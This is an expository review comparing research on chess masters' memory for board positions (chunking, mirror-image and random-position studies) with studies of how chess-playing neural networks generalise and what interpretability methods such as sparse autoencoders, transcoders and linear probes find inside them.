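They first tried the four versions on a simplified CHREST that stored every pattern together with its squares. The program learned from several thousand grandmaster positions and was then tested on 50 new ones. Averaged over 14 stages of its growth, it recalled 65.4% of the pieces in normal positions and 63.2% when the colours changed places. It recalled only 53.3% when the positions were reflected left to right, and 52.5% when both changes were combined. A player whose chunks recorded only relations between pieces should score the same on all four.

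Gobet and Simon then tested 25 people, who saw each position on a screen for five seconds and rebuilt it with a mouse. When questioned afterwards, none seemed to have noticed how the positions had been changed. The table puts the two versions that keep left and right as they were in one group and the two that reverse them in another.

| Group | Left and right unchanged | Left and right reversed | Drop, in points | Share of recall lost |
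|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (5) | 77.3% | 62.9% | 14.4 | 19% |
| Experts (11) | 49.7% | 38.6% | 11.1 | 22% |
| Class A (9) | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0 | 20% |
| CHREST | 64.3% | 52.9% | 11.4 | 18% |

People's recall dropped by 10.3 points on average, close to the program's 11.4. Masters lost the most points, but every group lost about a fifth of what it would otherwise have recalled, so the masters' drop was larger mainly because they normally recall more.

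Players still recalled about four-fifths as much as before. The CHREST simulation kept slightly more of its recall than the players did, even though all its chunks were tied to specific locations, because some of the patterns it had learned turn up in any version of a position. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the players' remaining recall to general knowledge of relations.

The errors suggest that players failed to recognise groups of pieces that had moved to new places. Masters left out an average of 2.0 pieces from a normal position and 6.0 from one reflected left to right, while the number they put on wrong squares rose only from 3.9 to 4.7. The evidence from chunk sizes is less clear. The largest chunk averaged 7.7 pieces in normal positions and 7.0 in left-right reflections, a difference that could be due to chance. Random positions had a much greater effect, with masters'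 largest chunks averaging 4.1 pieces, the same as for Class A players, compared with 11.2 in game positions.

Gobet and Simon conclude that chunks record both the colour and the location of pieces. Their human data support the claim about location much better than the claim about colour, since swapping the colours made no reliable difference to recall.

The mirror-image study removes Holding's main reason for a lower estimate. Gobet and Simon conclude that their results support the usual figure of 50,000 chunks, but the study tests whether chunks depend on location and doesn't count them directly. The estimate also depends on the program used to produce it. In later work with a fuller version of CHREST, a network of about 15,000 chunks came closest to the recall of a mixed group of masters and experts, and one of about 300,000 came closest to that of grandmasters.

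Masters surely have some general chess knowledge as well. Gobet and Simon give the example of the fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which players recognise anywhere on the board. They suggest that players recognise location-specific chunks faster because they have no details to fill in. If so, a five-second test favours knowledge tied to location, and a master with more time might rely less on that knowledge.

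### Patterns or constraints

Kim Vicente and J. H. Wang proposed a different account in 1998, the constraint attunement hypothesis. In their view, experts remember more when the material obeys constraints that matter for the goals of the domain and they pay attention to those constraints. The more constrained the material is, the larger the experts' advantage can be.

For chess, Vicente and Wang sketched five levels of constraint: the board and its pieces, the ways pieces can move, tactics, strategy, and the purpose of the game. For example, an expert who sees that White is attacking on one wing can expect certain tactics, which make some arrangements of pieces more likely. The expert then has fewer possibilities to choose between, so the position is easier to reconstruct. This account describes what makes a position memorable to an expert but doesn't specify what the expert has stored, so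 the knowledge could be much more general than a list of pieces on squares.

Both theories can explain why masters do slightly better than weaker players on random positions. In chunking theory, masters benefit from the few familiar groups that appear by chance. Vicente and Wang pointed out that the usual random positions keep the pieces of a real game, so an expert might benefit from knowing which pieces are normally left after 20 moves. To separate the explanations, they proposed choosing the pieces at random as well as the squares. They predicted that experts would then have no advantage, whereas chunking theory still implies a small one.

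In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters ran this test with 36 players, from weak club players to grandmasters. Their "truly random" positions could contain three black knights or lack a king, and only about one in 34 would have exactly one king of each colour. The players also saw game positions, ordinary random positions, and positions in which a third or two-thirds of the pieces were truly random. The players had five seconds for each board.

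| Group | Game | Random | Truly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (7) | 83.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| Masters and experts (12) | 61.3% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Class A and B (10) | 55.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Class C and D (7) | 40.1% | 12.3% | 12.0% |

Stronger players recalled more of the truly random positions, with a correlation of .34 between rating and recall. After allowing for age and general visual memory, Gobet and Waters estimated that a player rated 100 points higher on the British scale, roughly the gap between an average club player and a grandmaster, would recall about 1.25 more pieces. CHREST had predicted about 1.5. The stronger players were no better at using the mouse, did not report being more motivated, and showed no sign of guessing more.

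The skill advantage counts against Vicente and Wang's prediction that there would be none, but the evidence that chunks cause it is weaker. Grandmasters recalled slightly less than the group below them, and skill explained only about 10% of the variation between players. Gobet and Waters acknowledge that masters might just be faster at identifying the symbols for the pieces.

CHREST also made one large error. When a third of the pieces were truly random, it predicted that grandmasters would recall 53.0%, but they recalled 28.1%. Some players said they had concentrated on a small part of the board, such as the first row, whenever a position did not come from a game. Gobet and Waters tried limiting the program's simulated gaze to two rows, which brought its results closer to the human ones. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data and had not systematically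 recorded each player's strategy.

The more general part of Vicente and Wang's account was better supported. As they had predicted, the effect of skill was largest for game positions and shrank as positions became more random, although the differences between the most random kinds of position were too small to be reliable.

Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, reply that the hypothesis is not new and that chunking theory, with its later additions, predicts more. Players learn chunks from real games, so the chunks reflect the constraints of chess. De Groot had connected masters' memory with meaningful groups of pieces in 1946. Simon and Gobet also object that "constraint" is too flexible a term, because anyone explaining an unexpected advantage on a random board can nearly always find some constraint left in it, even if it is only that two pieces cannot share a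 square.

The predictions drawn from chunking theory have also changed. In another experiment, Chase and Simon gave players 30 seconds to study a position and then dictated moves from it at five seconds per move. They expected stronger players to lose their advantage when the moves were random legal ones, but these players kept much of it. Vicente and Wang counted this as evidence against chunking. Simon and Gobet reply that the expectation was a guess that Chase and Simon never checked with their program. Familiar groups survive random legal moves for a while, as in Saariluoma's dictated games, so the theory should have predicted the advantage. Simon and Gobet are probably right about that, but the episode shows how easily even the theory's creators could misjudge what it implied when they reasoned in words.

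### Networks on unfamiliar boards

Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game, which makes most memorised openings useless. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, used it to test a transformer with 270 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained the transformer on about 528 million positions, each labelled with the move preferred by Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The transformer receives a text description of the current board and outputs a move without search, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

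Mészáros and colleagues removed from the network's training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions can arise when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece.

The network chose legal moves in all of the ordinary positions the researchers tested, in 97.2% of positions with extra pieces and in 96.5% of Chess960 starting positions. It still chose a legal move 90.2% of the time on extreme boards the researchers composed, with up to 15 white knights. A network that had only memorised moves for familiar boards could hardly do this, so it must have learned something about how pieces move that also applies to unfamiliar positions.

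Choosing good moves was harder. The network picked Stockfish's first choice in 56.3% of ordinary positions, 22.7% of Chess960 starting positions and only 2.0% of the extreme boards. The Chess960 figure overstates the problem, because many opening moves are about equally good, so strong players could easily choose different ones. On puzzles with only one good move, the network scored 70.5% for familiar kinds of position and 67.7% for unfamiliar ones.

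Complete games provide a better comparison. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. But on the website Lichess, where it played people and other programs, its ratings were almost the same, at 1550 for standard chess and 1571 for Chess960.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches for a good move in the same way whatever the starting position, while people rely on memorised patterns and openings. A rating compares a player with others at the same game, so equal ratings would mean that the network lost about as much strength as its opponents did when the openings changed. If that is right, the network depends on familiar positions rather as a human player does. The evidence is rough, though, because the researchers couldn't control who played against the network.

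What a network learns also depends heavily on which positions it practises. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a small model with 25 million parameters, to name the best move in a position. One version learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions and another from 54,681 positions in games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself. Tang tested both on 300 forced-checkmate puzzles whose positions did not appear among the training puzzles. The puzzle-trained version found a correct move in 81.7% of positions and made legal moves in 98.5%. For the game-trained version, the figures were 2.2% and 28.3%.

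The experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of position from the effect of the number of positions. The second version had less than 0.5% as many positions to learn from as the first, and its training repeated them thousands of times, which encourages memorisation. This could explain why practice on one kind of position appeared to transfer so little to another.

The puzzle-trained version scored higher than ChessGPT, which has about 3 billion parameters, was trained on a wide range of chess material, and found a correct move in 27.9% of the positions. Tang attributes most such benchmark performance to pattern-matching and argues that high puzzle scores don't demonstrate an understanding of chess. The argument about scores is sound, but "pattern-matching" is a broad term. The patterns here must be more general than a stored list of boards and answers, because they worked in positions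 the puzzle-trained model had never seen. Tang's tests don't show whether they would also work outside puzzles.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested general-purpose language models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. They used three sets of 500 positions that differed in how familiar they were likely to be. Each position in the first set had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second set, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position and discarded any result that was in the database. For the third, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

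The table gives the percentage of answers that were not legal moves. (For GPT-5, it uses the answers that named a start square and an end square. The other two rows use standard chess notation.)

| Model | Familiar | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
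| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Move quality also declined. Pleiss and colleagues used Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 12 per move in familiar positions and 299, about the value of a knight or bishop, in positions with randomly placed pieces. It also wrote about five times as much reasoning for the random positions.

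Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves than on the weak ones. Finding a good move in an unusual position may be harder for anyone, but the rules are the same in every position. They conclude that the models don't apply the rules reliably in unfamiliar positions.

Random placement makes positions less familiar, but it also puts the side to move in check more often. This happened in 54% of the randomly placed positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check may only make a move that ends it. Depending on the model, positions in check accounted for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves in the randomly placed set. The lowest rate of illegal moves for any model was 21.9% in positions with check and 0.9% in positions without it. When the researchers left out positions in check, illegal moves still became more common, but by less. GPT-4o's rate, for example,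 rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% with random placement.

Mészáros and colleagues' transformer had a similar weakness. On the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is because it shields the king. These networks may therefore generalise better about how each piece moves than about whether the king is safe, which depends on pieces all over the board.

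Claude's answers reached the researchers' length limit on 200 of the 500 randomly placed positions, and excluding those positions lowers its rate from 72.0% to 54.3%. Pleiss and colleagues also note that an unusual board makes an unusual line of text, which a language model may break up in unfamiliar ways, so it could misread the board before applying any rule. The newest model in the study dates from February 2026, so the results don't cover later systems.

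The study has no human comparison either. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan as evidence that people keep to the rules on unfamiliar boards. Players in that experiment looked for checks on boards that showed the pieces as letters. Experts and novices both made errors less than 1% of the time, though the unfamiliar letters slowed them down. Spotting a check is a much smaller task than choosing a move on a scattered board, so the experiment supports the claim only indirectly.

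Gobet and Simon's mirror-image positions would make a cleaner test. Pleiss and colleagues argue that nobody can construct positions that are both unfamiliar and structurally the same as familiar ones, but a left-right reflection comes close. Except for castling, it doesn't change the pieces, the checks or the number of legal moves, but it puts the kings on squares where they rarely stand. If a model made more illegal moves on the reflected boards, neither checks nor missing pieces could explain the increase.

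These legal-move rates are averages over a sample of positions, and a model may do much worse on positions chosen to make it fail. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) train chess models on random games and on high-quality ones, then construct valid move sequences designed to force an illegal prediction.

### Weak moves and lost boards

The human experiments test memory, while the network experiments test which moves the network chooses. A master who recalls only four pieces from a scattered board might still find a decent move if the board stayed in view. Similarly, a network that plays badly on a strange board may represent it accurately and fail at a later step.

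In an earlier study, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested a chess model that receives only the moves of a game. Over 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, the model scored 69.6%, with a draw counting as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, it scored only 16.7%. Random openings often leave one side far ahead, but that can't explain such a large drop, because it should favour each player about equally and push the score towards 50%.

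Karvonen suspected that the model was predicting bad moves because the games looked like bad players' games. The model was trained to continue games as people had played them, so a weak move may be the correct prediction after a senseless opening. A linear probe for player skill supported this idea by classifying 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill.

Karvonen then tried steering, which means changing the strength of a feature inside a network while it runs. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and added a scaled version of the difference to the model's activations as it played. Its score after random openings rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. The model could evidently play these positions much better than it normally did, which means that much of the original drop was not a loss of ability.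 The rest might be, since the steered model still scored well below 69.6%.

The same explanation can't account for the results of Mészáros and colleagues, because their transformer learned only from Stockfish's preferred moves, so it had no weak players to imitate.

Researchers would need to examine a network's activations as well as its moves to find out whether it still represents an unfamiliar board. If the network receives the position as input, reading the pieces back out would prove little, because the input already contained that information. A model that receives only moves has to compute where the pieces are. Researchers could fit linear probes to its activations on real games and then apply them to games of random legal moves. If the probes stayed accurate, the model would be representing both kinds of board in the same way. If they failed but probes fitted to the random games succeeded,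 the model would be representing those boards in a different form. If both sets of probes failed, the model would probably either no longer represent where the pieces are or do so in a form that linear probes can't read.

No published study appears to make this comparison for chess. Karvonen's board probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, but he reports this only for real games kept out of training.

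The nearest evidence comes from the board game Othello. As Karvonen recounts, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on random legal Othello games and recovered the board from its activations, and Neel Nanda and colleagues later did the same with linear probes. Nanda and colleagues had poor results with a model trained on human games, possibly because it had learned from only about 130,000 games, compared with 16 million random ones. A model can therefore learn to represent the board from random games, but the successful model's representation wasn't tested on any other kind of game.

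## What do interpretability methods find inside chess-playing networks?

Nobody has a list of the features a language model should contain, so researchers usually judge an SAE by how few dictionary entries it uses and how well the model still predicts when the SAE's approximation replaces the real activation. An SAE can do well on both measures even if people can't make sense of its dictionary. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues could list the features they expected first and then check the dictionary against that list.

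### Checking a dictionary against the board

Their model has eight layers and was trained on 16 million human games played on Lichess. It predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs, with dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 entries, on its activations after the sixth layer, where probes had already recovered the board position accurately. The model represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than as white and black, so for simplicity the researchers used only activations from just before White's moves.

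Many entries responded to surface details of the text, such as particular characters. Others responded to the position. One responded to a knight on f3, and another to a rook threatening a more valuable piece anywhere on the board. A third responded to a knight on e2 when Black was to move and on e7 when White was to move. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that both cases are the same pattern, an opponent's knight one square in front of its back row, seen from either side of the board.

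Examples like these are easy to find among thousands of entries, so the researchers also scored each whole dictionary in two ways. Both scores turn an entry into a yes-or-no detector, which is "on" when its strength passes a chosen fraction of its maximum. Precision is the share of "on" cases in which the property is true. Recall, which here is a statistical term and has nothing to do with memory, is the share of true cases in which the detector is on. The F1 score combines them:

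$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector with many false alarms or many misses relative to its correct detections scores low.

The first score, coverage, measures how well single entries match single properties. For "white knight on f3", the researchers try every entry as a detector and keep the best F1. They do the same for each of the 768 combinations of piece and square, then average the results:

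$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the set of properties, $g$ is one of them, and $\phi_{i,t}$ is entry $i$ with its threshold set at the fraction $t$ of its maximum.

The second score, board reconstruction, measures how much of the position an analyst can recover by using the entries together. The researchers first go through 1,000 games and list, for each entry, every property that is true at least 95% of the time when the entry is on. In 1,000 other games, they then rebuild the board by placing all the pieces listed for each entry that is on, and compute F1 for the result. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a different rule for rebuilding the board could qualitatively change the results.

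The table gives the best scores. The second row comes from SAEs trained on a network with the same design but random weights, so it had learned nothing about chess.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The same paper also breaks the scores down by property, and there the SAE scores for piece locations are lower, at 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. The paper doesn't explain the difference. In both sets of scores, the SAE does much better on reconstruction than on coverage, and the probes do much better than the SAE. The probes show that nearly all of the board is present in the activations, so the SAE has lost some of that information.

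### How one entry can recover four pieces

Suppose that the score for a position counts six pieces, which are White's king on g1, White's pawns on f2, g2 and h2, a white knight on f3 and a black bishop on g4. One entry is on only when the king and all three pawns are in place, and a second is on only when there is a knight on f3. No entry that is on lists the bishop. The analyst uses the two entries to place five pieces correctly but misses the bishop. Precision is 5/5, recall is 5/6, and F1 is 10/11, or about 0.91.

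The castled-king entry does much worse on coverage. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 positions, White has a pawn on h2 in 700, a king on g1 in 400, and the complete formation in 200. The entry raises no false alarms as a detector for either piece. But it misses the h2 pawn in 500 positions, so its F1 for the pawn is 400/(400 + 500), or 0.44. It misses the king on g1 in 200, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The pawns start the game on those squares and often stand there without the king, so an entry for the whole formation can't be a good detector for one pawn.

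The real scoring would leave out the three pawns in this example. Karvonen and colleagues don't count pieces on their starting squares, because a model can infer many of them just from how far into the text it is. They show how much this matters with an SAE trained on the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. It scored 0.01 under this rule and 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted.

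Karvonen and colleagues say that reconstruction (0.85) exceeds coverage (0.48) for piece locations because many entries are precise detectors of configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. They don't measure how much of the gap these entries explain. It is fairly safe to infer that they explain only part of it, because the two scores would differ for other reasons as well.

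Reconstruction can combine several narrow entries for the same piece. One entry might respond to a knight on f3 in the opening and another to a knight on f3 in the endgame, with neither representing a group of pieces. Each would miss many cases, which lowers coverage, but together they may miss almost none.

Coverage and reconstruction scores are also averaged differently. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which applies the same tests to a model trained on Othello, notes that coverage gives every property equal weight, whereas reconstruction pools results over the squares. In chess, the very rare white king on a5 therefore counts as much towards coverage as a white knight on f3, while common pieces dominate reconstruction. The same study found that Othello coverage could not exceed 0.667 in the published test code, because a third of the properties in the average were empty squares, which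 the test ignores. A modest coverage score can therefore result partly from how the test calculates the average.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces a newer SAE design and reports no significant difference between it and four older ones on either chess score. The size of the dictionary does matter. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, SAEs with 8,192 entries had higher chess scores than those with 4,096, even though both sizes scored about the same on the usual measures. The 0.48 therefore describes a particular dictionary, not the number of separate piece detectors in the model. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) applies the same list of piece locations and the coverage score to a different kind of network.

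### What the random network could and couldn't do

SAEs score near zero at recovering piece locations from a network with random weights, even though it has received the moves, so training must have put that information into the trained network in a usable form. The random-weight baseline gives much weaker evidence of this for some of the other properties that Karvonen and colleagues tested.

| Property | Probe, trained model | SAE reconstruction, trained model | SAE reconstruction, random weights |
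|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

An SAE on the random network does almost as well as one on the trained model at detecting whether the player still has a queen. Karvonen and colleagues explain that some properties correlate with the move number or with patterns in the notation, such as the "0-0" that records castling. Players also have their queens in a large share of positions, so a detector that always output yes would score well. If the property were true in 85% of positions, its F1 would be 0.92.

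Even the perfect score for check is less impressive than it looks, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, and the trained model may only need to detect that sign at the end of the last move.

Forks and pins are a better test of chess knowledge, and the SAEs do badly on them. The SAEs may not be the cause, though, because probes trained with labels also do badly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, notes that probes scored below 0.95 on six of the 15 strategy concepts and that the SAEs did worst on the same six. Either this small model doesn't compute forks and pins reliably, or it represents them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

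### A catalogue of features from Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a much stronger player, and it receives the board itself as input. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Rui Lin and colleagues looked for the patterns the network uses in its calculations. They studied BT4, a version with 15 layers that keeps a separate list of 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which fine-tunes the same network, BT4 learned by imitating the results of searches in games the program played against itself. The patterns it uses are therefore not copies of human play. Without search, BT4 beat a player rated above 2100 by five games to nil.

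Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between squares, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the numbers for each square separately. Lin and colleagues built a sparse replacement for each part.

The replacement for the MLP is a transcoder. Unlike an SAE, which reproduces its own input, a transcoder takes the numbers that go into the MLP and tries to reproduce the numbers that come out:

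$$\mathbf{z} = \text{Top-}K(W_E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_D\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_D$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the MLP's input for one square and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the approximation of its output. Training adjusts the matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_E$ and $\mathbf{b}_D$. The list $\mathbf{z}$ holds the strengths of 16,384 features, and Top-$K$ sets all but the 30 largest to zero, which replaces the sparsity penalty in an ordinary SAE. Each active feature therefore corresponds to a small step of calculation that adds a certain vector to the output when a certain pattern is present in the input.

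For attention, they used low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each layer of BT4 has 32 attention heads, and each head carries many kinds of information between squares at once. Lorsa replaces them with 16,384 tiny heads, which Lin and colleagues also call features. Each carries a single number, and again only 30 can be active on any square. The analyst can see which squares the number came from and where it arrived. For example, one Lorsa feature is active on squares that the player's bishop can reach, and most of its activation comes from the bishop's own square.

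The average error of these replacements is less than 30% of the size of the true output, and they account for more than 60% of its variation.

To interpret a feature, Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where it was most active, wrote a rule such as "active on an opponent's knight", and tested the rule by computer. They counted a feature as active on a square if it reached 10% of its maximum strength. The table shows five of the 21 features in their catalogue.

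| Rule for when the feature is active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| On an opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Where the player's pawn can capture a piece | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| On squares that the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| On squares that an opponent's rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| On a skewer that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

In this kind of skewer, a check forces the king to move, and the checking side then captures the piece behind it. When the skewer feature is active, the rule holds 71.5% of the time, but the feature is active in only 11.6% of the cases that fit the rule. Lin and colleagues think the rules are broader than the features. The transcoder may have divided skewers among many features, each for a narrower type, so any one of them misses most skewers.

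That would explain the low recall, and it resembles the castled-king example, in which a precise entry missed most of the pawns. But a low score can also mean the interpretation is partly wrong. The feature might respond to something else that often occurs with a skewer. Lin and colleagues could test which explanation is right by finding the other skewer features and checking whether they cover the missing cases.

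Three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, also scored features from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. For consistency, transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's own neurons 2.05. The players didn't see where the Lorsa features' information came from, which probably made those features harder to interpret. They found the features mostly simple, with average complexity scores of 2.25 for transcoder features and 2.54 for Lorsa features.

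An earlier study of Leela, Poupart's *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), looked for features connected with plans. It combined the activation for the current position with the activation for a later position, taken from either the best line of play or a worse line. Training divided the dictionary into two parts, one meant to contain what both lines had in common and the other what distinguished them. Poupart describes one feature that seemed to involve protecting pieces and another that seemed to involve threats by rooks, and says that these were hand-picked.

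The distinguishing features were only slightly better than the common ones at separating good lines from bad. A classifier using the distinguishing features had an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the common features. Guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally frequent.

### Pieces, relations and formations

The features in these studies fall roughly into three kinds. Some respond to a single piece, such as a white knight on f3 in the language model or an opponent's knight on any square in Leela. Others respond to a relation that can occur anywhere on the board, such as a pin or the squares a bishop can reach. A few respond to a formation of several pieces on particular squares, such as a pawn on e4 with a knight on f3.

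Formations most closely match chess chunks, because a chunk joins several pieces and, as the mirror-image experiments showed, records where they stand. A single-piece feature is more like one element of a chunk. Relations are closer to the general knowledge that lets players spot a fork anywhere on the board, which Gobet and Simon distinguished from chunks. Most tactical features in Lin and colleagues' catalogue are relations, even when they involve three or four pieces. The catalogue includes no formation fixed to particular squares.

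Nobody seems to have published a count of the three kinds. Lin and colleagues call their catalogue non-exhaustive and say the field still needs a systematic classification. They chose 21 examples that they could interpret from 491,520 features (16,384 for each of two parts in 15 layers). Poupart grouped features automatically by when they were active, but many fitted no group.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest thing to a fair sample of a chess network's features. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on two middle layers of Maia-3, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. They described the first features in each layer's list. The order of the list is arbitrary, so this avoids picking the most attractive examples. Of the 38 features they published, they couldn't interpret six and only partly understood a seventh.

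Of the other 31 features, sorted by hand, about 17 are relations, such as a knight pinned by a bishop, a square that pawns of both sides control, or a square from which a knight can give check. About seven describe one piece, such as a king on or near its starting square. Only about four are formations or close to it. In one, an enemy pawn near the corner shelters its king and has an opposing pawn directly in front of it. Another marks a good square for a knight in positions with the pawn structure of the Queen's Gambit, a common opening. This somewhat resembles a template, with the pawns as the core and the knight's square as a slot, but the description is too short to tell whether the comparison holds. The remaining three don't fit neatly into any group. Another reader would probably move several features between groups, but would be unlikely to make formations the largest.

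Networks may learn formations even when an analyst finds no single feature for them. Like Leela, Maia-3 keeps a separate list of numbers for every square, and each activation of a feature belongs to one square. This design suits features such as "a square that my knight can reach". A formation of five pieces occupies five squares, so the network might represent it as five activations that an analyst wouldn't recognise as one unit. Karvonen and colleagues' language model has no lists for individual squares, so its activation at a given point in the text has to represent the whole board. This may be why they found many configurations in it, although it also differs from Maia-3 in size, input and training.

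The size of a dictionary doesn't show how many units a network has, because the researcher chooses the number of entries and the same content can appear in several of them. Lin and colleagues found three Lorsa features, in different layers, that all carry information about which squares a bishop controls. A count of entries would treat these as three units, although the vectors they add to the activation have almost the same direction. Their cosine similarities are between 0.82 and 0.97, where 1 means exactly the same direction and random pairs average 0.17.

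Karvonen and colleagues' method already produces most of the data needed to count formations. To reconstruct boards, they listed the pieces that each entry reliably indicates. The lengths of those lists would show how many entries indicate one piece, two pieces or ten. They report that many entries indicate configurations, but they don't give the lengths.

Even a long list wouldn't prove that an entry stands for a group, because some pieces nearly always appear together in real games. For example, when White has a bishop on g2, the pawn that started there has usually moved to g3. An entry that responded only to the bishop might also pass the 95% test for the pawn. A better test would check whether the entry stays on when the bishop is on g2 but there is no pawn on g3.

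Litman also studies the question of wholes and parts, using knight moves that fork the king and queen, attacking both at once. For each move, Litman switched off Maia-3's attention heads one at a time, recorded how much the move's score changed, and used the changes to calculate the average depth of the layers that mattered. When the rating given to the network rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.86 layers deeper for a fork. Litman then altered the positions so that the same knight move attacked only one of the two pieces. With the same increase in rating, the average moved 0.40 layers deeper when the knight attacked only the king and 0.34 when it attacked only the queen.

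The fork's shift is larger than the other two combined, which Litman takes as consistent with a fork feature that is more than the sum of its parts. But there's no reason to expect shifts in average depth to add up, and the network's top alternative to the fork also shifted by 0.29 layers. The result suggests that the network treats a fork differently from an ordinary check or attack on the queen, but it doesn't identify a single feature for the fork.

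### Weak play with the same information

In chunking theory, stronger players are those who have learned more chunks. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) looked for a comparable difference inside Maia-2, an earlier network that predicts the moves of players at a chosen rating. They used positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake when set to a low rating but plays the best move at a high one.

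The researchers wrote computer tests for 172 chess concepts and fitted linear probes for each at 11 rating levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Of the concepts, 128 concern whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins and dangers to the king. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy for a typical concept varied by about half a percentage point between rating levels. Probes fitted at the highest level were still about 93% accurate when tested at the lowest.

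Maia-2 can therefore play like a novice while its activations contain nearly the same information about threats and tactics as when it plays like an expert. Jiao and colleagues conclude, partly from experiments that alter parts of the network, that the rating mainly changes how the network uses this information. This doesn't contradict chunking theory, because the same trained network produces both styles of play. At a low rating, it is more like a strong player imitating a beginner than an actual beginner. A closer comparison would be to train separate networks on the games of weak and strong players and see whether they learn different features.

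Jiao and colleagues also trained SAEs on Maia-2. Training an SAE requires no labels, but they used labels to choose among dictionaries of different sizes, keeping the ones whose best entries most closely matched 93 labelled chess properties. These were the largest, with 16,384 entries. This is a sensible way to get a dictionary for studying known concepts, but it also means that the dictionary matches human chess concepts partly because they selected it for that.

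### Rebuilding a board and remembering one

A board reconstruction score of 0.85 and a master's score in the recall task measure different things, even apart from their scoring rules, though the numbers are similar. Chase and Simon's master placed 81% of the pieces correctly after one look at the puzzle positions.

The master had only five seconds to look, but the activations an SAE works on don't fade, so the analyst can examine them for as long as necessary.

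These methods also allow far more units than the three or so chunks that a master, on the later estimates, holds in short-term memory. An SAE's sparsity penalty discourages active entries but sets no maximum. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* treats averages of up to 150 active entries as the low end of its range for this chess model. An SAE with 100 active entries has at least three for every piece, even on a full board. Leela's transcoders allow 30 for each square, or 1,920 for the board in every layer. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't require a few units to stand for many pieces. Researchers could test whether they do by rebuilding each board from only the three most informative entries. Entries that worked like a master's chunks would recover most of the board, whereas single-piece entries would recover only three pieces.

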